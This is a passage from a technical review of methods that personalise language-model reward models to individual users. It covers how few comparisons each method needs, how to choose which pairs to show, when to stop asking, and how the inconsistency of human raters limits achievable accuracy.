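Here D is the number of dimensions, μ and σ are the means and standard deviations, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest style. If a long-answer style sits at +1 and a short-answer style at −1, with equal spreads and τ = 1, 97 per cent of the reader's weight goes to the long-answer style. That is very confident for three comparisons. Uncertainty about her preferences doesn't lower the figure, because the σ terms cancel when the styles have equal spreads. Uncertainty affects the weights only by shifting them towards widely spread styles.

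VRF also makes less confident predictions when the styles in a person's mix give different score gaps for a pair. It divides the average gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the gaps. Suppose a person weights two styles equally, and one scores the long answer 3 points higher while the other scores it 1 point lower. The average gap is 1 and s² is 4, so the gap shrinks to 0.62 and the predicted probability falls from 73 to 65 per cent. Dividing the gap never changes which answer scores higher, but it affects what the model learns and how confident it is.

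On PRISM, log loss fell to 0.635, from 0.686 for a pooled model that was barely better than chance. The average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027. Some of this improvement might be possible without personal codes, since shrinking all of a pooled model's score gaps by a constant factor chosen on held-out data also reduces overconfidence.

On PRISM, VRF's lead over PAL, the next best method, was largest with a single comparison, at 1.9 percentage points. Once the language model has read the comparisons, VRF computes the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit each person by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds. The difference is too small for an individual user to notice, but Lee and colleagues point out that for a million users it is ten minutes against more than 30 hours.

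### Learning where to start, or how to read examples

Meta-learning trains a model so that a little further training adapts it well. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use a form of it, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), to choose the starting weights, w₀, for a weighted sum of features. Training splits each rater's comparisons into a small part and a larger part. An inner loop starts from w₀ and takes a gradient step on the small part. An outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights on the larger part, then changes w₀ and the features to reduce that loss.

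One step for a new person is

w = w₀ + α·Σ(1 − σ(w₀·δᵢ))·δᵢ

where α is the step size and δᵢ is again the chosen answer's features minus the rejected one's. If w₀ is 0 for length and 1 for directness, the model gives the reader's three choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.27 and 0.73. The sum comes to (1.23, −0.46), and a step with α = 0.5 takes her to (0.62, 0.77). A full fit with a prior centred on the same point gave about 0.8 for both weights. The starting point plays the role of the prior's mean, and the size and number of steps determine how far she can move from it.

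On PRISM, Cai and colleagues used two features and one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.001. They report using the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If this step used Adam, each person's weights moved by about 0.001, which would barely affect predictions unless the feature scores were very large. Much of MRM's gain over a pooled model could then come from better shared features. But accuracy on new people rose as the method received more of their comparisons, so it does seem to have adapted to them somewhat.

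MRM also gives more weight in the outer loop to raters whose choices the model predicts badly. With the published settings, a rater whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold counts 2.7 times as much as one whose loss is 0.5 below it. This helps people with unusual tastes, but it also gives more weight to people who answer inconsistently, because both groups have high losses.

Cai and colleagues report 38 per cent accuracy on the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, up from 36 per cent without meta-learning. Chance alone could produce accuracy this low. If a model were 65 per cent accurate for every user and were tested on ten comparisons each, it would score about 37 per cent on the tenth with the worst results, so the low figure is not in itself evidence that these users have unusual tastes.

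Group Preference Optimization (GPO) does no fitting for a new person. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes GPO as adding a separate transformer, the kind of network that language models use, and training it on many groups to predict further preferences from a few examples. A group can be a single person. For a new person, the system puts their past comparisons in the transformer's input next to the answers it has to judge. It stores the comparisons themselves in numerical form instead of compressing them into a short code, so the network has to process them whenever it scores an answer.

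### Personalised DPO

Personalised DPO, which Kirk and colleagues tried on people in PRISM-X, puts the user code into the language model itself rather than into a preference model. Each person has an embedding

e = V·w

where V contains a small number of embeddings shared by everyone and w holds the person's user weights. The system places e in front of the prompt as soft tokens. These are lists of numbers in the positions where the embeddings of words would normally go, and the model processes them like words although they don't correspond to any.

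Training uses each comparison twice, once with the rater's own soft tokens and once with those of a generic user:

loss = α·ℓ(e_user) + (1 − α)·ℓ(e_generic)

ℓ is the ordinary DPO loss, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. If the reader picks the long answer, and the model's gap in favour of it is 0.7 with her tokens and −0.3 with the generic ones, the losses are 0.40 and 0.85. With α = 0.5, the total is 0.63. Because everyone's comparisons train the generic embedding, it acts as a pooled DPO model and gives people with no comparisons a sensible default.

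For a new person, an engineer can freeze the language model and V and fit only w, so the system stores only a few numbers per person. This is harder than fitting a logistic regression because w acts through the whole language model. A single best solution isn't guaranteed, and each step requires running the answers through the model again.

### Written profiles

SynthesizeMe, a method from 2025, stores a written description of the person. According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses a language model to generate possible explanations for the person's choices and combines them into a persona. It then picks the most informative past comparisons and puts them in a prompt with the persona. A language model can judge new answers from this prompt without further training, or engineers can train a preference model to use it.

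Zhang and colleagues' P-GenRM is a generative preference model, meaning it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It uses three of a person's past comparisons and the current prompt to write a persona and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each answer against those criteria. It gave 30 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity for one PRISM participant's request for music. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it gave 15 points to philosophical engagement, which was not on the list for the music request.

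Training begins with examples of this reasoning written by OpenAI's o3 and filtered for quality. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for choosing the same answer as the person and, at half the weight, for covering criteria that the person stated or a language model inferred. A final stage adds increasingly difficult pairs. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point without the reward for covering criteria and by about two without the reward for correct choices.

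When scoring, P-GenRM can generate several sets of criteria and average the results. It can also add scores based on the histories of similar people. Averaging the results from 16 sets of the person's own criteria and 8 from similar people raised accuracy on PRISM from 65.3 to 68.1 per cent. Using only the eight similar people gave 57.7 per cent, which suggests that the person's own history contains information that theirs do not.

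A written profile can describe tastes that the shared features miss. If the reader keeps choosing answers with citations, a language model can write "prefers answers that cite sources" even if no earlier rater cared about citations. But a profile can sound more certain than the evidence allows. A language model might write, from the reader's three comparisons, that she likes thorough answers that get to the point. No one could tell from that sentence that the comparisons barely changed the estimate of her taste for directness.

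Results with fewer comparisons suggest that a profile written from only one or two can be worse than none. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, P-GenRM reached 60 per cent accuracy with one past comparison, 65 with two and 73 with three, with no further gain from a fourth. A pooled model reached 67 per cent.

Some methods use existing text about a person as the profile. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a language model reads a person's history or a written summary of them, and a small network uses the model's internal numbers to rank candidate answers. The network learns from how closely each candidate matches something the person wrote, so it needs no comparisons. This is a sensible target for drafting messages in someone's style, but it is less suitable for choosing what they would like to read, because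 someone might write short emails and still want long explanations.

### Comparing results on PRISM

Three groups tested overlapping sets of methods on PRISM. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices predicted correctly. The first two columns cover people who were not in the training data. A dash means the group reports no result.

| Method | Cai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
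|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| GPO | 64.2 | – | 57.3 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 60.8 | 56.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 59.7 | – |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained preference model | 64.5 | – | 62.8 |
| The group's own method | 64.9 (MRM) | 61.6 (VRF) | 65.3 (P-GenRM) |

Figures are roughly comparable only within a column. VPL is 2.6 points ahead of PAL in the first column and 2.0 points behind it in the second. Cai and colleagues took their features from an existing preference model with 8 billion parameters, while Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion. The test data also differ. Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 people who had at least six conversations. Zhang and colleagues used a version of PRISM with 720 people, filtered to keep difficult comparisons on which personal taste was likely to matter.

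The papers also average accuracy differently. Cai and colleagues computed each person's accuracy and then averaged those figures, while Lee and colleagues averaged over all comparisons, which gave more weight to people who made more of them. On Reddit summaries, with up to 150 training comparisons per rater, the pooled model scored 68.2 per cent for new people in one paper and 60.4 in the other. This gap is several times larger than most differences between methods. Prompts also affect scores. In *P-GenRM*, o3 with no information about the person scored 56 per cent on PRISM in one experiment and 62 in another, which used a different prompt and a sample of the data.

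Each group's own method scores highest in that group's column, perhaps partly because people tune their own methods most carefully. Apart from these, no personal method beats the pooled model by more than 0.6 points. In the last column, GPO, VPL and PAL trail the pooled model by at least 5 points, but that model had also trained on unfiltered data, so the gap may be due more to the set-up than to the methods. LoRe's scores of 63.1 and 59.7 per cent give further reason to doubt the 71.0 per cent its developers published.

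MRM leads the pooled model by 0.7 points when both use the same features. Cai and colleagues report a larger lead, but it includes the effect of switching to a newer preference model for the features. P-GenRM leads by 2.0 points with one set of criteria and by 4.8 with 24. The comparison with 24 sets isn't quite fair, because averaging repeated judgements reduces noise and the pooled model judged each answer only once.

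Results are much more favourable on PersonalLLM, the dataset with simulated users. When new users' tastes were most varied, VRF predicted 95.1 per cent of their choices and the pooled model predicted 90.5 per cent. But even there, the pooled model beat VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF.

### Choosing a method

The numbers of answers below are those used in experiments or needed for a stable fit, and none is a proven minimum. The last column covers people whose tastes differ from the training raters'. For most methods, its entry is inferred from how the method works, because the experiments rarely tested such people separately.

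| Method | Answers needed | Stored per person | Can the person read and correct it? | Atypical users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | about one per feature, fewer with a good prior | one number per feature | Only partly, since labels for learned features are unreliable | Cannot represent a taste outside the features |
| VPL | 2 to 8, with simulated users | means and variances of the code | No | Unpredictable if no training rater had a similar code |
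| VRF | tested with 1 to 9 | the code or one weight per style | No | Become a mixture of the shared styles |
| MRM | a few conversations on PRISM, 50 comparisons on Reddit | 2 numbers | No | Start from the shared weights and move a short way; training gives hard-to-predict raters more weight |
| GPO | the same as MRM in the shared tests | the past comparisons | They could delete a comparison, but cannot see what the model infers from it | Depends on whether training included similar patterns |
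| Personalised DPO | no figure established for new people | the weights w | No | Limited to combinations of the shared embeddings |
| SynthesizeMe | a handful | a persona and selected comparisons | Yes, by editing the text | Can describe a new taste, if the judging model acts on it |
| P-GenRM | 3 | 3 past comparisons | Yes, but it rewrites the persona for each prompt, so a correction has to be stored separately | Can describe a new taste; adding scores from similar people pulls the result towards their group |

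## Choosing which comparisons to ask, and how many

A system needs fewer answers from a person when it can choose which pairs to show them. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model needed more than 40 randomly picked comparisons to predict a new user's preferences as well as it did from 15 picked by their selection rule.

### Why random pairs waste answers

Two answers drawn at random from the same language model are often similar. If they are equally long and direct, the invented reader's choice between them can't change the estimates of her weights on length and directness. Other pairs differ only in ways that her earlier choices have settled.

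A comparison adds little information if the model can already predict the answer. If Σ is the covariance of the weights after the answers so far, a new comparison with feature difference δ adds p(1 − p)·δδᵀ to the inverse of Σ, where p is the predicted chance that the person picks the first answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95.

An unpredictable answer can also be uninformative. The model might give a pair 50 per cent because there is little evidence about her taste, or because there is good evidence that she is indifferent. The variance of the predicted score gap, δᵀΣδ, is large only in the first case. Active selection therefore keeps an estimate of Σ and asks about a pair with high variance.

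### Choosing the reader's fourth comparison

After her three comparisons, the posterior covariance has rows (0.69, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.69). The table lists three candidates for the fourth comparison, with variances computed from the unrounded covariance entries.

| Difference in length and directness | What she would compare | Predicted chance of picking the first | Variance of the gap now | Variance after she answers |
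|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | long against short, equally direct | 67% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| (1, −1) | long and indirect against short and direct | 64% | 1.14 | 0.90 |
| (1, 1) | long and direct against short and indirect | 69% | 1.60 | 1.19 |

The last pair has the highest variance. If she picks the long, direct answer, her weights rise from 0.69 and 0.11 to about 0.9 and 0.3. If she picks the short, indirect one, they fall to about 0.3 and −0.3. In each case, the two weights move by about the same amount, so her choice shows how much she likes length and directness together, but not how much she likes each one separately.

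The difference between the two weights stays at about 0.6, and its variance at 1.14. That difference decides between her usual answers, one long and indirect, the other short and direct. After the fourth comparison, the system would still have about a 30 per cent chance of showing her the wrong one. If it will mostly face that trade-off, it should ask about (1, −1), even though the variance is lower. If it needs weights for general use, it can ask about (1, 1) and then (1, −1), which together separate the two tastes.

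### PReF's selection rule

PReF starts with a random pair. After each answer, it refits the weights and looks for the pair whose predicted gap could be furthest from the truth, given all the weights that are still plausible. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the current estimate, which gives the largest possible error a simple form:

largest error = constant × √(δᵀH⁻¹δ), where H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δᵢδᵢᵀ + βI

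The sum runs over the comparisons so far, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With a standard normal prior, β is 1 and H⁻¹ is the posterior covariance, so PReF ranks pairs by the same variance as in the table.

If δ has a fixed length but can point in any direction, the best choice is the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. In the reader's case, this is the (1, 1) direction. PReF can then have a language model write a pair of answers, one with features equal to half the eigenvector and the other with features equal to minus half.

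The rule leaves out p(1 − p) for the new pair, so it can select a pair whose result is nearly certain. It also selects pairs using only the learned features, so it will never test a preference about citations if φ leaves them out. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the reduction from 40 answers to 15 with real people. In their study of 28 volunteers, they fitted everyone's weights to answers to selected questions and used randomly chosen questions only to evaluate the result.

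A method can also choose comparisons without using weights. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) estimates the probability that the new person resembles each earlier user, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice between two screens. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about whom the person resembles. A pair is uninformative if all the likely matches would choose the same screen.

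### Learning while the person uses the system

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects comparisons during ordinary use. A person sends a request, sees two answers and picks one. It needs no data from other users. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to score text for this person.

The language model writes both answers in parallel, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For the first answer, T-POP picks the token with the highest sum of the language model's probability and the network's score. This answer is its best guess at what the person wants. For the second answer, it adds a bonus for uncertainty:

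bonus ∝ √(gᵀV⁻¹g)

Here g is the difference between the two answers' gradients, where an answer's gradient lists how much its score would change with each of the network's parameters. V accumulates these differences from earlier pairs. If the score is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is φ, so the bonus has the same form as PReF's measure. After each choice, T-POP retrains the network on all the choices so far. When the person stops giving feedback, T-POP writes only the best guess.

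To test the bonus, Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who wanted concise answers, and scored T-POP's answers with ArmoRM, a separate preference model. After 20 comparisons, T-POP scored 0.64, compared with 0.51 when the second answer was a random sample and 0.53 when the bonus favoured tokens the language model was unsure about, a kind of uncertainty that has little to do with what the person likes.

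Each question requires the person to read an answer written partly to gather information, which may be worse than the best one available. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) measures this loss as regret, the sum of how far each displayed answer falls short of the best one. If the best three answers are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 to the person, showing the first two gives a regret of 0.1 and showing the last two gives 0.7. Since the system must show two different answers, the 0.1 is unavoidable, and anything above it is excess regret.

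The CODuel method learns a prior over tastes from earlier users' sessions and uses it for each new user. In tests with simulated students who each asked 24 questions, its excess regret was 44 to 48 per cent lower than that of random pairs. This was 54 to 57 per cent of the reduction possible with the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight. These figures don't separate the benefit of the prior from that of choosing good pairs.

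### What happens when answers are wrong

People misread answers, click carelessly and change their minds. Qu and colleagues imitated this by reversing some of the simulated user's choices across 100 comparisons. The ArmoRM score fell from 0.656 with no reversals to 0.649 at a nominal reversal rate of 30 per cent, 0.610 at 50 per cent and 0.493 at 90 per cent. An untrained network scored 0.451.

T-POP concludes that its method tolerates moderate noise. We should expect some tolerance, because reversing fewer than half of a person's choices at random weakens a preference without changing its direction. If a gap of 2 leads someone to pick the longer answer 88 per cent of the time, reversing 30 per cent of the choices lowers this to 65 per cent, the rate a gap of 0.63 would produce.

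But at 50 per cent, with 49 of the 100 choices reversed, T-POP still kept 78 per cent of its gain over the untrained network, even though the data contained almost no information about what the user wanted. Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from something other than correct answers, so the small loss at 30 per cent is weak evidence that T-POP is robust to wrong answers.

Qu and colleagues also concentrated 21 reversals in one third of the session. The score was 0.645 when the reversals came early, 0.643 when they came in the middle, and 0.656 when they came late, which was also the score with no errors. With 17 reversals spread over the whole session, it was 0.651. These differences are too small to rely on, but early mistakes could plausibly do more harm than late ones. T-POP refits on the whole history, so an early mistake counts no more than a late one in the fit, but it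 also affects which pairs the person sees afterwards.

### How performance grows with the number of answers

The table collects results for new users at different numbers of answers, all with simulated users. Win rates are against the initial model's answers.

| Method and data | Measure | 5 | 10 | 20 | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF, Attributes | win rate | 77% | 83% | 85% | – |
| VPL, Attributes | win rate | 78% | 80% | 80% | – |
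| PAL, Attributes | win rate | 56% | 59% | 61% | – |
| PReF, augmented PRISM | win rate | 77% | 80% | – | – |
| T-POP, one user who wants concise answers | ArmoRM score (0.39 before) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 at convergence |
| RFM, UltraFeedback | accuracy | – | about 70% | – | slight gains beyond 30 |

The PReF paper describes the Attributes figures as a measure of how well each method predicts choices in the text, but as win rates in the caption. Either way, PReF improves little after the tenth answer.

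Shenfeld and colleagues claim that their method, PReF, can infer a user's preferences from ten answers, while Barreto and colleagues say that theirs, RFM, adapts well with as few as 30. The two methods were tested on different tasks. PReF had to produce text that a user liked better than a default, which can succeed even if the weights are only roughly right. RFM had to predict choices between existing answers, including close ones. PReF fitted eight weights to users who had two traits each on Attributes, while RFM fitted up to 128 to users with 13 likes and dislikes. PReF also chose which questions to ask, and RFM did not.

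Barreto and colleagues' simulated users never contradicted themselves, which makes learning easier. The reader picks the long answer only two times in three. If she compared several pairs that differed in the same way, the probability that most of her choices favoured the long answer would be 79 per cent after five comparisons, 88 per cent after 11 and about 97 per cent after 31. It may therefore take a few dozen answers to find even the direction of this one mild taste.

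A preference that is easy to state in words may need no comparisons. In the test with the concise user, AMULET, which takes the preference as text, scored 0.67, slightly more than T-POP at convergence. For the simulated PRISM users, however, using the instructions that the real participants had written won only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for PReF after five comparisons.

### Designing the pairs

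Unless a comparison is meant to test length, its two answers should be about equally long. Otherwise, someone who seems to prefer the more direct answer may really prefer the shorter one. One way to make such a pair is to have a language model revise an answer in one respect and leave the rest alone. In the volunteer study, Shenfeld and colleagues produced each personalised answer by revising the default one, and asked for a single paragraph in both cases.

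Qualities that the model measures can vary in the same comparison if the pairs are balanced. One comparison with feature differences (1, 1) and one with (1, −1) together give about twice as much information on each weight as one with (1, 0) and one with (0, 1), because each answer depends on both weights. This works only if the features capture the relevant differences, so any quality outside φ still has to stay constant.

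The system should randomise which answer appears on the left. If it always puts its best guess there, a habit of picking the left-hand answer will look like approval. Randomising turns this bias into noise, and the fit can estimate the bias if the model adds a constant to the left-hand answer's score. Simulated judges can see each pair in both orders, and Puech and colleagues also swapped the labels A and B. Showing a person each pair in both orders would double the number of questions.

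People should also be able to say that two answers are equally good. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, discard ties and choices that change with the order of the answers, and count only the remaining comparisons towards the total. But a person would still have to answer the discarded questions, and a tie is evidence that the gap between the two answers is small. The fit can treat a tie as half a choice for each answer. A tie on the (1, 1) pair would move the reader's weights to about 0.6 and 0, between the weights that the two possible choices would give.

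The fit can use strength of preference in a similar way. "Slightly better" might count as 0.6 of a choice for one answer and 0.4 for the other, and "much better" as 0.9 and 0.1. These weights are assumptions, and one person may say "much better" where another would say "slightly better", so a builder should check on held-out comparisons that the weights improve predictions.

Finally, the questions should cover the kinds of request the person will make. Ten comparisons about train times can't show that someone wants long answers about medicine. T-POP performed just as well when requests came from four datasets, but its simulated user wanted the same trait in every answer. Puech and colleagues mix requests for definitions, calculations and explanations, since a student may want a proof for one and numbered steps for another. Their model has a weight for each of six teaching styles and a seventh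 for a score of how well each style suits the question. This lets the preferred style vary with the question without separate weights for each kind of question.

A few questions should be chosen without the selection rule. Repeated questions measure the person's consistency, random pairs give a fair test of the model, and an open-ended question may reveal a quality that φ doesn't include.

### When to stop

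Stopping after a fixed number of questions is a poor rule, because ten comparisons that vary only length leave the reader's taste for directness unknown. Shen and colleagues instead measure the remaining uncertainty by dividing the average standard deviation of the weights by its value before any answers. For the reader, this ratio is 0.83 after three comparisons. Because it uses an average, the ratio can fall even when the model has learned nothing about one of the weights.

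The ratio can also stay high after the answers have become useful. Their method uses the weights to blend 16 to 29 specialised copies of a language model. With simulated users, ten comparisons were enough for the blend to beat an equal mixture in all three tasks. Yet in simulations with 10 and 25 comparisons, the uncertainty intervals were about as wide as those from the prior alone.

It is better to stop asking when more comparisons are unlikely to improve what the person sees. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, UserAlign, that does this for a fixed pool of responses to one prompt. UserAlign takes the best response under the current weights and finds the other response that could beat it by the most under any weights still plausible. If that margin is at most a threshold ε, it stops and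 shows the current best. Otherwise it asks the person to compare the two.

They prove that the chosen answer is within ε of the best with high probability, but the proof requires treating a very large set of weights as plausible. With two features, weights of length at most 3 and 95 per cent confidence, the set after ten answers includes all allowed weights whose total log loss is within about 60 of the minimum. The total log loss on ten answers is at most about 30 for any allowed weights, so the set excludes none of them.

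In practice, UserAlign assumes that people never make mistakes and keeps only the weights that reproduce every choice. A single mistaken choice can then permanently exclude the true weights. If no weights fit all the choices, the method keeps only its best estimate of them. With one estimate left, no other answer can score higher than the leading one, so the method stops asking questions. An inconsistent person could therefore end the questioning early and receive an answer chosen as if that estimate were certain.

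A builder can keep the idea but use the posterior, which allows for mistakes. For each of a set of typical pairs, take the answer the system would show and compute the largest plausible advantage of the other:

advantage = −(estimated gap) + 1.645 × (standard deviation of the gap)

For each typical pair of answers, the system can calculate an upper bound on the advantage of the answer the model ranks lower. Under the fitted model, there is a 5 per cent chance that the true advantage is larger than this bound. The system can stop asking for comparisons when the bound is below 0.4 for at least nine in ten of these pairs. If the lower-ranked answer had an advantage of 0.4, the person would pick it 60 per cent of the time. A builder can choose a stricter limit when mistakes matter more.

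For the reader's usual pair, the estimated gap is 0.57 with a standard deviation of 1.07, so the largest plausible advantage is 1.19 and the system should keep asking. If she keeps picking the long answer two times in three, about eight more comparisons of this kind will bring it below 0.4. An indifferent person would need about 50, so the rule also needs a cap. After 20 comparisons, the largest plausible advantage for such a person would be about 0.6. The system could stop there and show whichever answer the pooled model scores higher.

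## Measuring how reliable a person's answers are

People shown the same two answers a week apart sometimes choose differently. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Without knowing that limit, a model's builder can't tell whether 65 per cent accuracy is poor or close to the best possible. The basic measurement is test-retest agreement, the share of repeated comparisons on which a person picks the same answer both times.

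### Repeats, swaps and rewordings

To measure how consistently a person answers, the system shows an earlier pair again without showing the earlier choice. The delay must be long enough that the person judges the pair afresh instead of remembering what they picked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend showing at least 20 other items in between, and using a separate session if possible. They also argue that many of the answers used to train AI assistants may not reflect preferences at all.

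They also estimate that measuring one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, which is more questions than many personal models use in total. A builder will usually have to measure typical agreement across a panel of people who each repeat a few comparisons. If 50 people repeat four comparisons each and agreement is near 68 per cent, the estimate will be accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

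Repeating a pair with the sides swapped is a weak test for a habit of picking the left-hand answer. Suppose the left-hand position adds 0.5 to an answer's score for the invented reader, whose preference for long answers is worth 0.7. She would pick the same answer both times in 57 per cent of pairs repeated in the same order and 53 per cent of pairs repeated with the sides swapped. Only a very large sample could detect that difference. Since the system should randomise the order anyway, it is easier to count how often she picks the left-hand answer, which would be 61 per cent of the time with this habit and 50 per cent without it.

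Rewording the prompt while keeping both answers the same tests whether a person's choice depends on the phrasing. The new prompt must ask for the same thing, so it can't add a criterion such as completeness. Some people will change their choice even when the identical comparison is repeated, so the effect of wording is only the disagreement beyond what those repeats produce.

### From agreement to a noise ceiling

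Suppose a person has a stable preference on every pair, and each answer departs from it with chance e, independently of the others. Two answers to the same pair match if both follow the preference or both depart from it, so the agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

If the agreement rate A is 68 per cent, 2A − 1 is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the error rate e is 0.20. A model that predicted every stable preference correctly would then match a new answer 80 per cent of the time. This is the noise ceiling, and no model can do better on average. It is higher than the agreement rate because agreement is measured between two noisy answers, while a perfect model's prediction has no noise.

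The same reasoning converts a model's measured accuracy into the share of stable preferences it gets right, q:

accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

If e is 0.20, a model that correctly predicts 65 per cent of answers also correctly predicts 75 per cent of the underlying preferences (q = 0.75). A 2-point lead over another model in predicting answers then means a 3.3-point lead in q. The small gaps between methods on PRISM may therefore understate real differences, although the value of e for PRISM is unknown.

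A departure need not be a mistake, because under the Bradley-Terry model anyone with a mild preference will sometimes pick the other answer. A score gap of 1.39, for example, gives an e of 0.20. The reader picks the long answer two times in three, so her e is 0.33. If asked again, she would agree with her earlier choices 56 per cent of the time, and no model could predict more than 67 per cent of her choices.

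The formula assumes that e is the same for every pair. If it varies, the ceiling is lower than the formula implies. For example, a person might answer 36 per cent of pairs the same way every time and guess on the rest. Agreement would still be 68 per cent, but the best possible accuracy would also be 68 per cent, because no model can predict guesses better than chance. Agreement of 68 per cent is therefore compatible with any ceiling between 68 and 80 per cent.

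It also assumes that departures are independent. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, they agree with themselves more often, but their answers are no more predictable from the text, so the estimated ceiling is too high.

Finally, the formula assumes that the preference itself does not change. The reader's choices at first sight would match the ones she makes after a week's thought only 44 per cent of the time. That makes 2A − 1 negative, so the formula has no solution. Agreement that stays below half over many repeats therefore suggests a systematic change. Smaller changes are harder to spot because they look like a higher e.

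### Seventy-five choices repeated after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like an assistant to use what it has stored about them. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model wrote one answer in each pair with access to facts about the participant and the other without those facts. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

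They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 per cent). Agreement was 74 per cent (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. The formula gives a ceiling of 85 per cent for the first group and 71 per cent for the second.

These figures are rough. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for overall agreement would run from 57 to 79 per cent, which puts the formula's ceiling between 69 and 88 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, since the answers come from only ten people. Stronger preferences should be more repeatable under the Bradley-Terry model, but the 15-point difference has an interval from about −7 to 37, so this sample can't confirm that prediction.

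Participants could also answer "about the same". A change from "slightly better" to "about the same" apparently counted as a disagreement, although it is much smaller than reversing a preference. Counting it this way probably makes slight preferences look less stable than they are. The formula also doesn't allow for a third option.

The paper's preference model predicted 72.8 per cent of the strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the agreement of 73.9 per cent. But agreement is the lowest value the ceiling could take. If e is similar across the pairs, the ceiling is about 85 per cent, and a better model could gain another 12 points.

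### Repeated choices about kidney patients

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of repeated choices, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants made 60 comparisons per session in up to five sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled. Of the 1,410 people who started, 404 completed at least three valid sessions. The results cover only those 404, who may have been unusually conscientious.

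On average, 6 to 20 per cent of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their most common answer. This rate is roughly e, so the corresponding agreement ranges from 89 down to 68 per cent. People were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split.

A noise ceiling therefore depends on the set of pairs as well as on the person. A system that selects pairs it can't predict will often pick ones the person is nearly indifferent between, and the person will answer those less consistently. A builder should measure agreement on the same kind of pairs that the accuracy test uses.

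Participants who took longer to decide also tended to be less consistent. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used the mouse to track the reading of 300 people as they compared AI answers. They found that longer reading times went with less agreement between people, while re-reading an answer went with more agreement. Response times might therefore help identify unreliable answers without repeating any questions, but this study measured agreement between people, who can disagree with one another and still each be consistent.

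Some people's choices also changed over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers and found that the models' predictions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. In three of four tests, these models' errors also grew with the number of comparisons since training.

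Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been tired, in which case a builder should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) note in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, an earlier study of repeated scenarios, that asking people only once is reasonable if they would give the same answers later.

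### Answers with no preference behind them

People might also answer inconsistently because they have no preference to report. Philip Converse, a political scientist, found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to ratings of AI answers and distinguish four types of response. Each example in the table shows the same AI answer scored by one PRISM participant on different occasions.

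| Type | What produces the response | Example and scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but must give a score | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
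| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeats the question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

Of 44 such repeats, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose these repeats because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often people are inconsistent.

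The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of the content. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them. The "Hello" scores may instead have varied because PRISM participants rated answers side by side. A standard greeting might get 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones.

To estimate how common inconsistency is, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts in PRISM whose answers the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (19.9 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the median person was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their own pairs.

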